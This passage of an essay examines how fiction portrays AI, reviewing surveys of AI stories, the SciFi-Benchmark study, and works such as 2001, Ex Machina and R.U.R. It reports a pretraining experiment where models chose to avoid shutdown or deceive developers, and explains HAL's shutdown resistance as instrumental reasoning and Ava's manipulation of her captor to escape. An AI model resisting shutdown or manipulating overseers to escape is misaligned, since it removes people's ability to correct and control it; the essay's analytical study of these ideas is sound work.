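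Random assignment deals with self-selection, since the researcher decides who sees a film. But such an experiment measures the effect of one more film on people who already know dozens. The control group in Cologne had not read the kidnapping story, whereas almost any adult in a control group for *The Terminator* would know the plot, even without having seen it. An experiment could therefore find that one more film has no effect, even if a lifetime of films has greatly changed people's beliefs.

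Researchers can get much closer to a proper control group with language models, because they can train a model from scratch and leave out most of the text about AI. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a fairly small model and gave them scenarios with two options, one of which was misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving the developers. The version trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned option 45% of the time, against 31% for the version with most discussion of AI removed. Adding artificial documents about misbehaving AIs raised the rate to 51%, while adding documents about well-behaved ones cut it to 9%. The rise to 51% did not extend to questions that the added documents had not covered. After the further training that turns a model into an assistant, the version given documents about misbehaving AIs chose the misaligned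 option less often than the version trained on ordinary web text. The experiment shows that training text about AI can affect a model's choices, but not how much of the effect comes from stories, because the removed and added texts mixed fiction with news and research.

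## What do surveys of AI fiction find?

Critics of fictional AI mostly argue from a few famous films, and their opponents can usually name a film that breaks the pattern. Several researchers have instead gathered a hundred or more works and tallied what the AIs in them are like, why they go wrong, or what an audience might learn from them. Their results support parts of the critique. But the researchers chose which works to include, so their surveys are also filtered evidence, in this case about stories.

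### 115 AIs chosen for variety

Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022), in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, scored the features of 115 fictional AIs. Six critics and one writer from the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of Japan helped choose them. The works date from 1912 to 2019, and nearly all come from Japan or the United States. Most are prose fiction, and only seven are films.

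Two experts scored each AI from 0 to 1, on a five-point scale, for 11 features, including how friendly it is to people, how conscious it is, and how much it acts together with other AIs. For human shape, an animal-shaped AI got 0.25, and one with some human part, such as a neck or a hand, got 0.75. The experts mostly agreed. Their kappa was 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The researchers then used a clustering method to put AIs with similar scores together, and settled on four groups.

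| Group | Number of AIs | Examples | Human shape | Consciousness | Network connection | Acting as a group | Friendliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 46 | Astro Boy, the robots of *I, Robot* | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.84 |
| Buddy | 26 | HAL 9000, the combat aircraft Yukikaze | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| Infrastructure | 25 | Skynet, Wintermute in *Neuromancer* | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
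| Machine | 18 | the Robot Mother in "The Mechanical Mice" | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.58 |

Human-type AIs live among people as individuals, and their most common job is housework. Buddy-type AIs are mostly vehicles and equipment that work alongside a person. Infrastructure-type AIs run buildings, networks or whole societies. Machine-type AIs do one job without learning much, and cause harm by being inflexible.

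Most of the AIs in these works are conscious. The three groups that average above 0.8 for consciousness contain 97 of the 115 AIs. We would expect this if writers need characters whose motives an audience can follow, since it is hard to sympathise with or resent something with no inner life. The human-type AIs almost always act alone. Their average of 0.01 for acting as a group, together with the spread of the scores, implies that only one of the 46 scored above zero.

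The friendliness scores are more surprising. They average about 0.73 across all 115 AIs and 0.82 in the infrastructure group, even though that group includes Skynet. These scores offer little support for the view that stories nearly always make AI an enemy.

However, the experts were looking for variety across periods and media, and for works that were influential or unusual. Where several AIs were alike, they included only the original. Suppose a library has 1,000 stories, of which 900 are about humanlike robots, 60 about ships' computers and 40 about networks. If experts pick ten clearly different examples of each, a third of their sample will be humanlike robots, although the true share is 90%. The actual figure of 46 in 115 is therefore a poor guide to how often readers meet a humanlike AI, and it may well be too low.

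Leaving out copies makes sense when counting what writers independently believe, but a measure of what audiences absorb should include every copy, and preferably every ticket sold.

The same rule complicates the survey's most interesting result, that the kinds of AI in fiction changed over time. Osawa and colleagues found no infrastructure AI earlier than Shinichi Hoshi's *Voice Net* (1970), in which an AI made up of telephone networks recommends things to people much as the internet now does. In their table, infrastructure AIs make up none of the 12 AIs up to 1945, 14 of the 74 from 1946 to 1995, and 11 of the 29 since. The share of human-type AIs falls over the same periods, from 7 of 12 to 32 of 74 and then 7 of 29. These shares are approximate because the paper's text gives slightly different totals for the periods. Writers seem to have taken their ideas of AI from the technology around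 them, moving from artificial servants to networks once networks existed.

That may be true, but the selection rule alone would produce some of this pattern. Once *Astro Boy* and *I, Robot* are on the list, a similar robot from 2010 doesn't qualify because it is a copy, but a new kind of network does. The share of humanlike robots on the list would fall even if writers created as many as ever. The idea of AI as infrastructure is also older than 1970. In Murray Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe" (1946), a household computer on a shared network starts answering anyone's questions, however dangerous. In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), machines manage the world economy.

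### Why fictional AIs make bad decisions

The Japanese survey cannot show whether fictional AIs hate people, because none of its 11 features was a motive. In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) collected reasons for bad behaviour on a far larger scale, because they wanted difficult situations for a test of robot ethics. They asked a large language model to list works in which an AI or robot behaves well or badly, list the decisions each AI or robot makes, and label the reasons for the bad decisions. The labels cover 13,058 moments from 783 works.

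The most common reason fictional AIs went wrong was misreading instructions (14.8%), followed by utilitarian calculation, or harming some people for a supposed greater good (14.6%), conflicting goals (11.9%) and poor judgement of risk (11.3%). Self-preservation accounted for 5.1%, and neither hatred nor revenge was among the twenty most common reasons. If these figures are right, the usual complaint about malevolent machines applies to a small part of the genre, and most fictional AIs go wrong while trying to do a job.

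There is good reason to doubt the figures, because the model worked from memory, without the scripts or novels, and some of its labels are strange. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", a robot called Radius leads a revolt in which robots kill their makers. The model classed this as a case of misread instructions, on the grounds that the robots' purpose was to serve. Most people who have seen the play would call it a slave revolt. The model gave the same label to a little cleaning robot in *WALL-E* that leaves its assigned area because it cannot bear the dirt. Each of these counts as one decision in the figures.

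Sermanet and colleagues report another such mistake themselves. The model described Skynet's nuclear strike in *The Terminator* as a logical step to preserve the planet, but in the film Skynet is defending itself. They argue that this does not matter for their purpose, since an invented dilemma can test a robot as well as a remembered one. That is reasonable for a test, but such mistakes matter to anyone who uses the labels as a survey of fiction.

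The model also listed "lacks empathy" and "lack of empathy" as separate reasons, and did the same with "mission priority" and "mission prioritization". The twenty most common reasons add up to only about 70%, so if the percentages are shares of all the labels, nearly a third of the labels are rarer ones. Hatred, revenge, resentment and rage could together be fairly common without any of them reaching the top twenty. The percentage also falls sharply from 3.7% for the seventh reason to 0.5% for the eighth, which suggests that the model kept reusing a few labels.

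The full list of 824 works also includes 95 non-fiction books, among them a standard AI textbook and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom's book supplied an AI that is told to make people smile and paralyses their faces into a grin. The example is a thought experiment about badly specified goals, not a plot device, but it still adds to the count of misread instructions.

The surveys give only a rough impression that many AIs in well-known stories act on flawed orders rather than hatred. HAL has to keep a secret from the crew it serves, and the autopilot in *WALL-E* obeys an order that no longer makes sense. Critics who describe fictional AIs as simply full of hate overlook such cases. The surveys' percentages are not reliable enough to establish how many there are.

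### Can a clever machine misunderstand its orders?

Sermanet and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, situations based on six works and asked it which actions would be desirable. Its judgements matched those of three human raters 79.4% of the time, counting only the answers on which all three agreed. The decisions of the AIs in the original works matched 21.2% of the time. When given a written list of rules to follow, the model matched the raters up to 95.8% of the time.

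They argue that misread instructions are not a realistic danger, because a modern model understands what people want so much better than the AIs in stories do. They apply this to a well-known thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips converts the whole Earth into them. An AI that misunderstood its orders so badly, they say, would be unlikely to have the broad abilities needed to take over an economy. They call this the Paperclip Paradox and see it as a challenge to the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.

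A household robot that causes disasters by taking every order literally is a less convincing character in 2026, when people give AI systems vague instructions every day and mostly get what they meant.

But the orthogonality thesis is about an AI's goals, and the test measured a model's knowledge. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips could understand that nobody wants to be turned into paperclips and do it anyway. Developers also train models like Gemini to behave acceptably, so its good answers do not show that intelligence produces good values on its own. One of the paper's results points the other way. When the researchers told the model to swap its ideas of good and bad, its agreement with the human raters fell from 79.4% to 23.3%. With the same abilities, it now approved of most of what people rejected. This shows only that instructions can reverse a model's judgements, not that a model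 could have any goal at all, but it gives little reason to think that ability and good values go together.

The project did produce an unplanned example of the storytelling filter. Sermanet and colleagues had the language model turn the situations into rules for real robots, and one rule based on *R.U.R.* forbade violence against humans "unless in immediate self-defense". Someone designing a warehouse robot would be unlikely to think of that exception, which comes from a play about a war. The researchers had to add a further step to remove it, but they were not surprised to find it, given how often science fiction revolves around conflict.

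### How much of the plot is fighting?

In *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, a paper in the management journal *M@n@gement*, Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025) measured something close to conflict. They searched the Internet Movie Database (IMDb) for films about robots or AI, found 113, and collected 565 pages of plot synopses. A program called Alceste cut the text into short passages and grouped them by shared words. It placed 73% of the text in six classes, which the researchers then named.

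The largest class, at 27% of the sorted text, is "antagonist". Its typical words include "grab", "fire", "door", "shoot" and "gun", and it draws mainly on the *Terminator* films. The second largest, at 22%, is "support", in which AIs help people. Its typical words are "ship", "fight", "escape", "rebel" and "battle". So the plot is about fighting whether the AI is friend or foe, and these two classes make up almost half of the sorted text. The smallest class, at 8%, is "institution", which covers AI as part of government or the military, as in *WarGames*.

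These are shares of text, not of films. A synopsis can cover twenty years of research in a sentence and then spend a page on a gunfight. The classes also partly separate one franchise from another. The typical words for "support" include "falcon", presumably from the *Star Wars* ship *Millennium Falcon*, and those for another class include "matrix". Peiro and colleagues did not compare their films with films on other subjects, which might contain just as much fighting. That would be consistent with the critics' view that AI films are full of conflict for the same reason that other films are.

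The two surveys seem to disagree about hostility, since the Japanese experts' AIs were mostly friendly, while "antagonist" was the largest class in the synopses. The choice of works may explain much of the difference. The experts chose mainly novels and short stories, and included each kind of AI only once. The keyword search used to find the synopses includes every sequel, so it can count Skynet several times. The critique of fictional AI may therefore be fairer to cinema than to science fiction as a whole.

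### The fears that need no villain

A survey can also map the range of what people imagine without counting how often each idea occurs. Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, did this with 300 works. They describe four hopes, each paired with a fear, and argue that control links each hope to its fear.

| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
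| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
| Gratification: AI fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people no longer need each other |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turns against us |

Only an uprising requires the AI to be an enemy. In the other three cases, people may get roughly what they hoped for and lose something they valued more, with no battle and perhaps nobody to blame. These fears can still make good drama. The film *Her*, in which a lonely man falls in love with his computer's operating system, has no villain.

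This shows that people have imagined less dramatic dangers, but not how common those dangers are in fiction. The four pairs would give uprising and alienation equal space even if writers had produced a hundred stories about uprisings for every one about alienation. The 300 works also include non-fiction, so some of the less dramatic fears may come more from essayists than from storytellers.

### What films leave out

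To find what stories leave out, a researcher needs an independent list of what they could have included. Chris Noessel's *Untold AI* (2018), a study on a website about the technology in science fiction, is unusual in having such a list. Noessel listed the lessons about AI that an audience could reasonably take from each film or series. He then listed the recommendations in a handful of manifestos and books about the future of AI, and looked for matches between the two lists.

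He found matches for 22 recommendations and none for the other 27. Films and series convey that an AI's goals should agree with ours, that people should be able to switch it off without retaliation, and that governments should ban autonomous weapons. They do not convey that an AI should say how confident it is and be able to explain its reasoning, or that anyone affected by its decision should have the right to ask a human to review it. They also leave out research funding, a wider range of people involved in design, liability law, and help for workers whose jobs are disrupted.

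The last of these fits well with Cave and Dihal's map. The fear of becoming redundant is old, but Noessel found nothing on screen about managing the labour market. A man losing his job to a robot is much easier to dramatise than a retraining scheme.

Much of what is missing concerns slow work by many people. Noessel points out that building something is slow and repetitive, and often doesn't look right until just before the end, so films reduce it to a montage. He gives a different explanation for the missing recommendation that AI should be reliable. Nearly every AI on screen works as its makers intended or goes wrong spectacularly, so audiences rarely see one that is merely unreliable. The omission is striking because real chatbots sometimes invent references.

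We would expect these gaps if the storytelling filter removes plots without conflict or a decisive individual. But some of the 27 recommendations would be missing from films on any subject. "Legislators should understand AI better" is policy advice, and a film about nuclear power or banking would be unlikely to convey its equivalent. The manifestos also reflect what their writers thought urgent around 2018, and do not give probabilities. A missing recommendation therefore shows that filmmakers and experts focus on different things, but not that filmmakers have misjudged a risk. Noessel alone decided what each story taught and whether it matched a recommendation, so another viewer might have reached a different number.

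Noessel's sample favours famous works, which he accepts because he was interested in effects on society, and more people see the blockbusters. A small group started the list at a retreat in a Norwegian hotel that had been a location for *Ex Machina*, writing every screen AI they could remember on sticky notes. Noessel then added titles from Wikipedia and IMDb. Seven film franchises, including *Star Wars*, *Transformers* and *The Terminator*, supply 31 of the 119 entries, and *Black Mirror* another eight. He notes that franchises carry too much weight in the results.

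Noessel also left out most comedies, along with devices with mundane benefits and almost no risk, such as the automatic doors in *Star Trek*. These doors seem to judge whether a person means to walk through them, which would take impressive AI. Leaving them out makes sense in a study of lessons about AI, but it removes some of the dullest and most successful AI in fiction from his count. Anyone who used his list to estimate how often fictional AI is dangerous would get too high a figure.

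The manifestos recommend finding ways to measure when an AI is becoming dangerous, but Noessel found no film or series that conveys this. It would make a good plot, because police and courtroom dramas are full of people who look for early signs of wrongdoing, and an investigator of suspicious AIs would fit in easily. Noessel first wrote that he had no idea why nobody had made such a film. He later suggested that a writer would have to explain the AI and then its monitor before the story could get going. If he is right, the gap exists because audiences in 2018 did not yet know enough about AI, and such stories should become easier to tell as more people use it.

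## Why do fictional AIs want what people want?

Most fictional AIs, whether they serve people or attack them, have wishes that a person would recognise. They are lonely, afraid of dying, or tired of taking orders. One reason is that an audience has to understand what a character wants before it can care whether the character gets it. The other is allegory, in which characters and events stand for something else. A robot that stands for a slave wants freedom because slaves do.

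Many stories combine dramatic purpose with allegory, but the two weaken a story as evidence in different ways. A writer with a dramatic purpose may be trying to imagine an AI, but picks the motive that audiences will follow most easily. A writer of allegory may have no view about AI. A rough test for allegory is to replace the machine with a human. A story about robot slaves who revolt would make much the same point with human slaves. The story of HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey* would not work with a human in HAL's place, because it depends on a computer that everyone believes incapable of error.

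### What HAL is afraid of

In Stanley Kubrick's 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, HAL runs a spaceship bound for Jupiter. HAL reports a fault in a part that turns out to be sound. Bowman and Poole, the two astronauts who are awake, discuss disconnecting HAL where they think it can't hear them, but it reads their lips. It kills Poole and three hibernating crew members, then refuses to let Bowman back into the ship, telling him the mission is too important for him to jeopardise. Bowman gets in anyway and starts removing HAL's memory. HAL says it is afraid and can feel its mind going.

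HAL's resistance to being shut down can be explained without the fear that audiences recognise in it. Suppose a system's only goal is to complete the mission, and it can predict what will help or hinder that. It will work out that it can't complete the mission while it is off, so preventing a shutdown is a step towards the goal, like saving fuel. The system need not dislike being off or have any idea of death. Researchers call such an aim instrumental because the system pursues it for the sake of something else.

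Arthur C. Clarke, who developed the story with Kubrick, put both explanations into his novel *2001: A Space Odyssey*. His HAL regards disconnection as death because it has never slept and doesn't know that one can wake up again. But it also sets out, without bitterness, to remove the crew and continue the mission alone.

The two explanations lead to different predictions in situations that the film does not show.

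| Situation | An AI that is afraid of being off | An AI that only wants to finish its task |
|---|---|---|
| It has finished the task | Still resists shutdown | Has no reason to resist |
| An identical system will take over the task | Still resists shutdown | Has no reason to resist |
| Its operators will leave it running but change its task | Has no reason to resist | Resists, because the original task would go undone |
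| Its operators promise to switch it on again in a week | May accept the promise | Resists only if a week's delay would harm the task |

An AI that fights to stop people from correcting its instructions could be as dangerous as one that fights for its life, but a change of instructions makes a less dramatic scene than a death.

We can't tell from HAL's plea to Bowman which explanation is right. People tend to pity the frightened, so a system that felt no fear might still say it was afraid if it predicted that this would make Bowman stop. The filmmakers seem to have wanted viewers to be unsure. When a television interviewer asks early in the film whether HAL has emotions, Bowman answers that it acts as though it does, that its programmers designed it that way to make it easier to talk to, and that he doesn't think anyone can truthfully say whether the feelings are real.

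The instrumental explanation relies on assumptions too. The system has to pursue its goal persistently, understand that people might switch it off, and be able to stop them. Its developers must also have failed to make it accept shutdown. Any of these assumptions could be false of a particular AI, but people can investigate each one, whereas HAL is afraid only because Kubrick and Clarke wrote it that way.

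Hermann objects that viewers who take such characters for real forget that machines do not have intentions. Viewers who see through the convention can make a different mistake. Having decided that HAL's terror is unrealistic, they may dismiss his behaviour too, although it can be explained without emotion. A computer that cannot fear death might still act to prevent its own shutdown, just as a chess program defends its king very well without having feelings about it.

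### What Ava is escaping from

The script of *Ex Machina* includes the unemotional explanation. Caleb, a programmer, has come to test a robot named Ava, who asks him what will happen to her if she fails. She seems to fall in love with him, and he arranges to unlock the doors. She then kills Nathan, the man who built her, and leaves Caleb locked in the house.

In *Ex Machina*, Nathan tells Caleb that the real test was whether Ava could escape. He had made Caleb her only way out, and to use him she would need imagination, sexuality, and an understanding of other people. If Nathan is right, Ava showed Caleb affection in order to escape and abandoned him once he was no longer useful. This explanation doesn't require her to resent anyone, since a system with the same goal would have treated a kind jailer the same way.

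But some of what Ava does is hard to explain this way. She tells Caleb that if she could go anywhere, she would go to a busy city crossing to watch people, and at the end of the film she does. She smiles on her way out of the house, when there is nobody to deceive. In old recordings, one of her predecessors batters a door until her arms break. An AI whose only goal was to get out would have nothing left to do once outside. The film-makers gave Ava a prisoner's longing for the world, and without it the ending would show only that she had passed a test.

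Hermann reports that Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics who advised the director of *Ex Machina*, thought it a great film because people could spend the rest of the evening arguing about whether Ava is conscious. Hermann finds that question interesting but thinks it reveals little about risk. The film supports her view, since Caleb ends up locked in whether or not Ava is conscious.

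### Motives learned from human writing

Hermann does find one part of *Ex Machina* plausible. Nathan trained Ava on data from his company, a fictional counterpart to Google or Facebook, and an AI that learned from records of human social life might well learn to manipulate people. Current language models do learn from human writing, which contains many examples of people pleading, flattering, bargaining and fearing death, as well as the plots of films about AI such as *2001*.

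A machine that begs its operators not to switch it off may be continuing the text in the way that human writing, including fiction about AI, makes likely. This is a third possible explanation, besides fear and a plan. The 2026 experiment by Tice and colleagues offers some support for it. A model trained on little text about AI made fewer misaligned choices, such as avoiding shutdown, but it still made some, so training on such text can't account for all of the behaviour.

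Some humanlike behaviour therefore now occurs in real AIs as well as fictional ones, but this does not mean that writers foresaw it. Kubrick and Clarke made HAL afraid for the audience's benefit, not because they expected computers to learn from screenplays. Motives that come from text may also be easier to change than the human ones they resemble, such as the fear of death, which few people lose by changing what they read. In the same experiment, adding documents about well-behaved AIs made misaligned choices much rarer.

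### Servants made of clay and flesh

The allegorical motives have a much longer history, which starts with the wish for a better servant. LaGrandeur (2013), in *Artificial Slaves, and Their Relevance Today*, begins this history with Aristotle, who in the *Politics* imagines looms and musical instruments that understand orders and work by themselves. Medieval and Renaissance writers later described artificial people. In Robert Greene's sixteenth-century play *Friar Bacon and Friar Bungay*, a scholar makes a talking bronze head that he hopes will build a wall around England and answer hard questions in mathematics and philosophy.

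Some of these writers thought that such beings were possible. *Ancient Definitions of Personhood and Difficult Social Precedents* (LaGrandeur, 2014) describes the earliest known recipe for a homunculus, a small artificial human, which survives in a Latin translation from Arabic. The maker mixes human sperm with a phosphorescent stone and implants the mixture in a cow or a sheep. According to the recipe, a creature raised in the right way will report on distant events. The maker can also cut it open alive and smear its fluids on his feet to walk on water.

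In Jewish legend, a golem is a figure of earth that a holy man brings to life. It was at first a sign of its maker's wisdom, but by the sixteenth century it was mainly a servant. One manuscript from that time tells of Samuel the Pious, whose golem waited on him during long journeys through Germany and France but could not speak. Several Kabbalists (Jewish mystics) believed that speech could not exist without reason, and took the golem's silence as proof that it was less than human.

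Aristotle made the same argument about human beings, holding that some lacked the reason to govern themselves and were natural slaves, and sixteenth-century writers applied it to the native peoples of the Americas. Paracelsus, the physician who wrote the most detailed recipe for a homunculus, classed those peoples with nymphs, giants and other "wild men". So the artificial servant resembled a human slave long before anyone wrote about robots, and LaGrandeur shows that its makers already had trouble controlling it. The stories combine the pleasure of extending one's powers with the fear that master and slave will change places.

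Isaac Asimov later called this fear the "Frankenstein complex", after Mary Shelley's 1818 novel, in which a scientist's creature turns on him. The New Atlantis' *Machine Morality and Human Responsibility* (2011) notes that earlier creatures like the golem and Frankenstein's monster might do small-scale damage, whereas Karel Čapek's robots destroy the human race. According to Glass Bead's *machines and the ethics of miscegenation*, stories of robot revolt grew directly out of nineteenth-century fears that slaves would take revenge.

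### The robots who wanted nothing

In Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923, English version by Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair), a factory on a remote island makes artificial workers of flesh and bone. Its engineers have left out everything that does not help with work, including pleasure and fear. A robot costs 150 dollars fully dressed and three-quarters of a cent an hour to run. The plot is odder than the story of oppressed workers rising up that people usually remember.

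Helena Glory, a visitor from the Humanity League, wants to free the robots and get them wages. The managers ask what the robots would buy. The general manager, Domin, offers to have his robot typist, Sulla, cut open to prove that she is a robot. Sulla doesn't object, and says only that she would "cease to move".

These robots are slaves by any human standard, yet they don't mind. A few have fits in which they throw down their work and gnash their teeth. Helena thinks this may be the beginning of a soul, while the engineers call it a breakdown. Workers like these wouldn't revolt, so Čapek has another character give them wishes. Helena persuades Dr Gall, who runs the experimental department, to make some robots more human, hoping they will then hate people less.

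One of the altered robots, Radius, refuses to work and says he wants no master. Helena suggests putting him in charge of other robots, and he replies that he wants to be master over people. When Gall threatens him with the mill that destroys faulty robots, his heart flutters with fear. Most writers give a machine human motives before the story begins, but Čapek's robots acquire them as part of the plot.

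The characters disagree about what caused the revolt. Gall blames his alterations. Busman, the business manager, points out that Gall altered only about one robot in a million, and blames the number of robots instead. Robots were bound to become stronger than people some day, he says, and the company made as many as customers would buy. Before the revolt, robot soldiers had already killed more than 700,000 civilians, apparently in obedience to their commander's orders.

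People have also stopped having children, because the robots have made humans superfluous. Universities petition for limits on production, but the shareholders refuse and governments want more soldiers. Even before he learns that the robots have orders to kill everyone, Gall says that humanity is finished. *R.U.R.* contains at least two disasters that could happen without resentful machines, but the last act before the epilogue is about the siege of the house.

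After George Bernard Shaw and G. K. Chesterton took part in a public discussion of *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* in London, Čapek replied that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots", according to a Seton Hill University page on the play. The epilogue fits his remark. When asked why the robots killed everyone, the robot Radius says that anyone who wants to be human must slaughter and dominate, and recommends reading history.

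But Čapek also had technology in mind. Jordan, in *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'*, quotes his comment that "the product of the human brain has escaped the control of human hands". Busman's speech about demand is a fair warning about that loss of control, and a reader can take it seriously without believing an AI would share Radius's ambitions.

### Whose side is the story on?

Writers after Čapek kept the robot slave but disagreed about whom to support. The historian Dustin Abnet, quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, found that the most common robot story in American science fiction of the 1920s and 1930s was about white men who used cunning and strength to regain authority over their robots. These stories expressed the same fear as *R.U.R.*, but the masters were the heroes and they won.

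Asimov disliked stories in which robots turn on their makers, and gave his own robots built-in laws against harming or disobeying people. But he kept the assumption that robots would resent being controlled. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), his robot psychologist, Susan Calvin, says that all normal life resents domination, especially by an inferior, and that only the law against harming people stops a robot from killing the first person who gives it an order. She does not explain why a manufactured mind would share this resentment.

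Later films and series mostly took the robots' side. In *Blade Runner* (1982), manufactured workers called replicants, who live for four years, escape to Earth to demand more life from the man who designed them. Their leader tells the policeman hunting him that being a slave means living in fear. In the television series *Westworld* (first aired in 2016), visitors to a theme park kill and rape lifelike robots, and the staff then erase the robots' memories. The robots begin to remember, and they rebel.

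Michael Crichton's film *Westworld* (1973), on which the series is based, has the same park but gives its robots hardly any motive. They malfunction, and a robot gunslinger hunts a guest for the rest of the film without expressing any grievance. The film works well enough, so an audience does not always need a machine with feelings. It may be enough to know what the machine is trying to do, as with a shark. A series that follows robots as its main characters for many hours needs to give them much more motive, and slavery provides a grievance that viewers already understand.

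The allegory also changes the people it represents. In *The Whiteness of AI*, Cave and Dihal observe that film-makers cast white actors as the rebels even in stories plainly modelled on slave revolts, such as *Blade Runner*. They argue that white audiences associate intelligence and power with white people, and so imagine any machine able to overthrow them as white. This is an interpretation of well-known examples rather than a count, and there are exceptions. In *Ex Machina*, Nathan keeps a second robot, Kyoko, as a servant. She is played by the Tokyo-born Sonoya Mizuno and, like the golem, never speaks. If Cave and Dihal are right, white audiences' ideas about superiority influenced who was cast as the slave, which is another reason not to treat these characters as studies of machines.

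### From slave revolt to forecast

There were good reasons to expect enslaved people to rebel. They were exhausted and in pain, and their owners could sell their children. They would have wanted rest, safety and a family whether or not anyone had enslaved them, and owners used force to deny them these things. Many people resisted, and abolition removed the cause of their resistance.

In the allegory, a robot takes the slave's place. Viewers see it work without pay, suffer cruelty and then revolt. Each event seems to lead naturally to the next only because the writer has already given the robot a slave's wishes.

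A viewer who applies this to the shipping company that told its AI to reduce delays will wrongly infer that the AI will come to resent the company for owning it and working it day and night, and will rebel unless the company treats it better or sets it free. Ownership and long hours harm people because of needs that people already have. This AI doesn't get tired, and if it wants shorter delays, it gets what it wants by rerouting ships all night.

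The viewer has to explain where a wish for freedom would come from. The AI might have picked it up from human writing, or its developers might have trained it in by accident. Or the AI might want to avoid interference because interference causes delays, which is the instrumental reasoning that could explain HAL. Somebody could test or dispute each of these explanations. A viewer who starts from *Blade Runner* is unlikely to look for one, because the replicants already want freedom in their first scene.

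If revolt comes from oppression, an AI that people treat well should be safe. But if the shipping AI came to favour a pattern in the port logs instead, it would rebuild the harbours however well its owners treated it. And an AI that people treat with contempt may never resist if, like Sulla, it has no wishes for them to frustrate.

Freedom is an even worse guide to a remedy. It was the right remedy for slavery because slaves were entitled to it, and because most freed people wanted lives that were compatible with other people's. But releasing the shipping AI from human control would remove the main obstacle to its plans for the harbours. Even in *R.U.R.*, better treatment does not satisfy Radius, who leads the revolt although Helena has given him a library to run and saved him from the mill. He is no more evidence about AI than the replicants are, but people who cite the play in favour of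 freeing machines overlook him.

In the stories that Abnet describes, a determined man can always put the robots back in their place. Someone who learned about AI from them would conclude that control is easy, while someone who learned from *Westworld* would conclude that control is the whole problem. Both would be mistaking a writer's sympathies in a conflict between people for information about machines.

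Walton argues in *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* that people who picture the harms of AI as an uprising will find it hard to see harms with no human equivalent, such as automated surveillance or the unequal effects of automated decisions on minorities. Recent fiction still features uprisings. Hugh Howey's story "Machine Learning" (2018), for example, is about robots who build a lift into space and move towards a righteous revolt. Walton finds little in it about how machine learning works, apart from the title.

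### What the allegory is good for

The allegory can still be valuable, because it was seldom meant as a forecast. Dihal (2020), in *Enslaved Minds*, compares *R.U.R.* and *Blade Runner* with the history of real slave revolts and argues that such stories offer a new way to think about human slavery. Viewers who cheered for the replicants may think differently about a revolt they had only read about in a textbook. Walton is less impressed, and compares the genre to stories that ask us to sympathise with weapons while those weapons are killing people nearby.

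The allegory is most informative about the owners. The history LaGrandeur describes suggests that people who profit from a servant find reasons to think the servant doesn't count, as the managers in *R.U.R.* cheerfully do for a whole act. We could reasonably expect the same of companies that sell the work of AI systems, if those systems ever had interests of their own. History provides real cases to support this prediction because it is about people. Companies can also have the opposite incentive. Hermann warns that they can use machines that convincingly imitate emotions to manipulate customers, and a company doing this would gain if the public believed the emotions were real.

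Whether an AI could have moral status, meaning that its interests would matter for their own sake, is a separate and real question. Scholars were arguing about artificial beings centuries before *R.U.R.*, and they took the question literally. LaGrandeur describes a medieval commentator who held that a homunculus was less than human, so its maker could use it as he liked. William of Auvergne, a thirteenth-century bishop, thought it wrong to create any artificial animal just to kill it for some other purpose. Alonso Tostado objected that a living homunculus would need a rational soul, which only God could provide, so the maker would be trying to force God to provide one.

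Hermann sees the current debate about robot rights mainly as a distraction from human rights. She mentions Sophia, a talking robot that seemed to have more rights than Saudi women after Saudi Arabia made it a citizen in 2017. That is a strong objection to the priorities of the people involved, but it doesn't show that no machine could ever suffer. The stories can't show that one could, either, since we know Ava's predecessor is desperate to get out because an actress plays her that way.

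Čapek jokes about how little we can learn from appearances. Helena refuses to believe that Sulla is a robot, because Sulla is pretty and speaks four languages. Minutes later she mistakes the human managers for robots and promises them the League's help. Some Kabbalists denied that the golem had reason because it was mute, and speech was at least a test that the golem could fail. A language model trained on human writing can talk fluently about fear and freedom whether or not it has any experiences. Unless its developers have trained it to avoid the subject, we should expect such talk either way, so it is weak evidence of experience, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. Better evidence would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from what happens inside the model while it talks.

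## Why can the fictional AI be beaten?

Muehlhauser argued that a fight makes a better story when either side could win. If so, what the AI manages to do in the story has to stay close to what its opponents manage, even though the characters often call it all-knowing.

Chess Elo ratings show how small a gap in ability can settle a contest. A player rated d points below an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. That is 24% for a player 200 points behind, 9% at 400 points and 1% at 800. The best chess programs are several hundred points ahead of the human world champion, so a match between them would have little suspense. War leaves more room for luck than chess does, and a writer can give the humans a head start, but a superintelligence far ahead in everything that mattered would still win too reliably to be much use in a thriller.

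The 2024 short film *Writing Doom* dramatizes this problem. According to the synopsis in jpluimers's blog post *Writing Doom* (2025), a team of television writers has to make a superintelligence the villain of their next season, with help from a newcomer who knows machine learning. The more seriously they take its abilities, the less their human characters can do to stop it.

### Devices of defeat

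Most writers give the AI a weakness, and the same few weaknesses keep coming back.

| Weakness | Example | How the AI loses |
|---|---|---|
| A single core | *I, Robot* (2004) | A detective destroys the central computer, and the robots it controls stop fighting |
| A logical paradox | "I, Mudd", a 1967 episode of *Star Trek* | A man tells an android that he is lying, and it seizes up trying to work out whether this is true |
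| Arrogance | *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015) | The robot Ultron keeps a prisoner alive within reach of a radio, and she signals its location |
| A blind spot about love | *The Matrix* (1999) | A program shoots the hero dead, and a woman who loves him brings him back |
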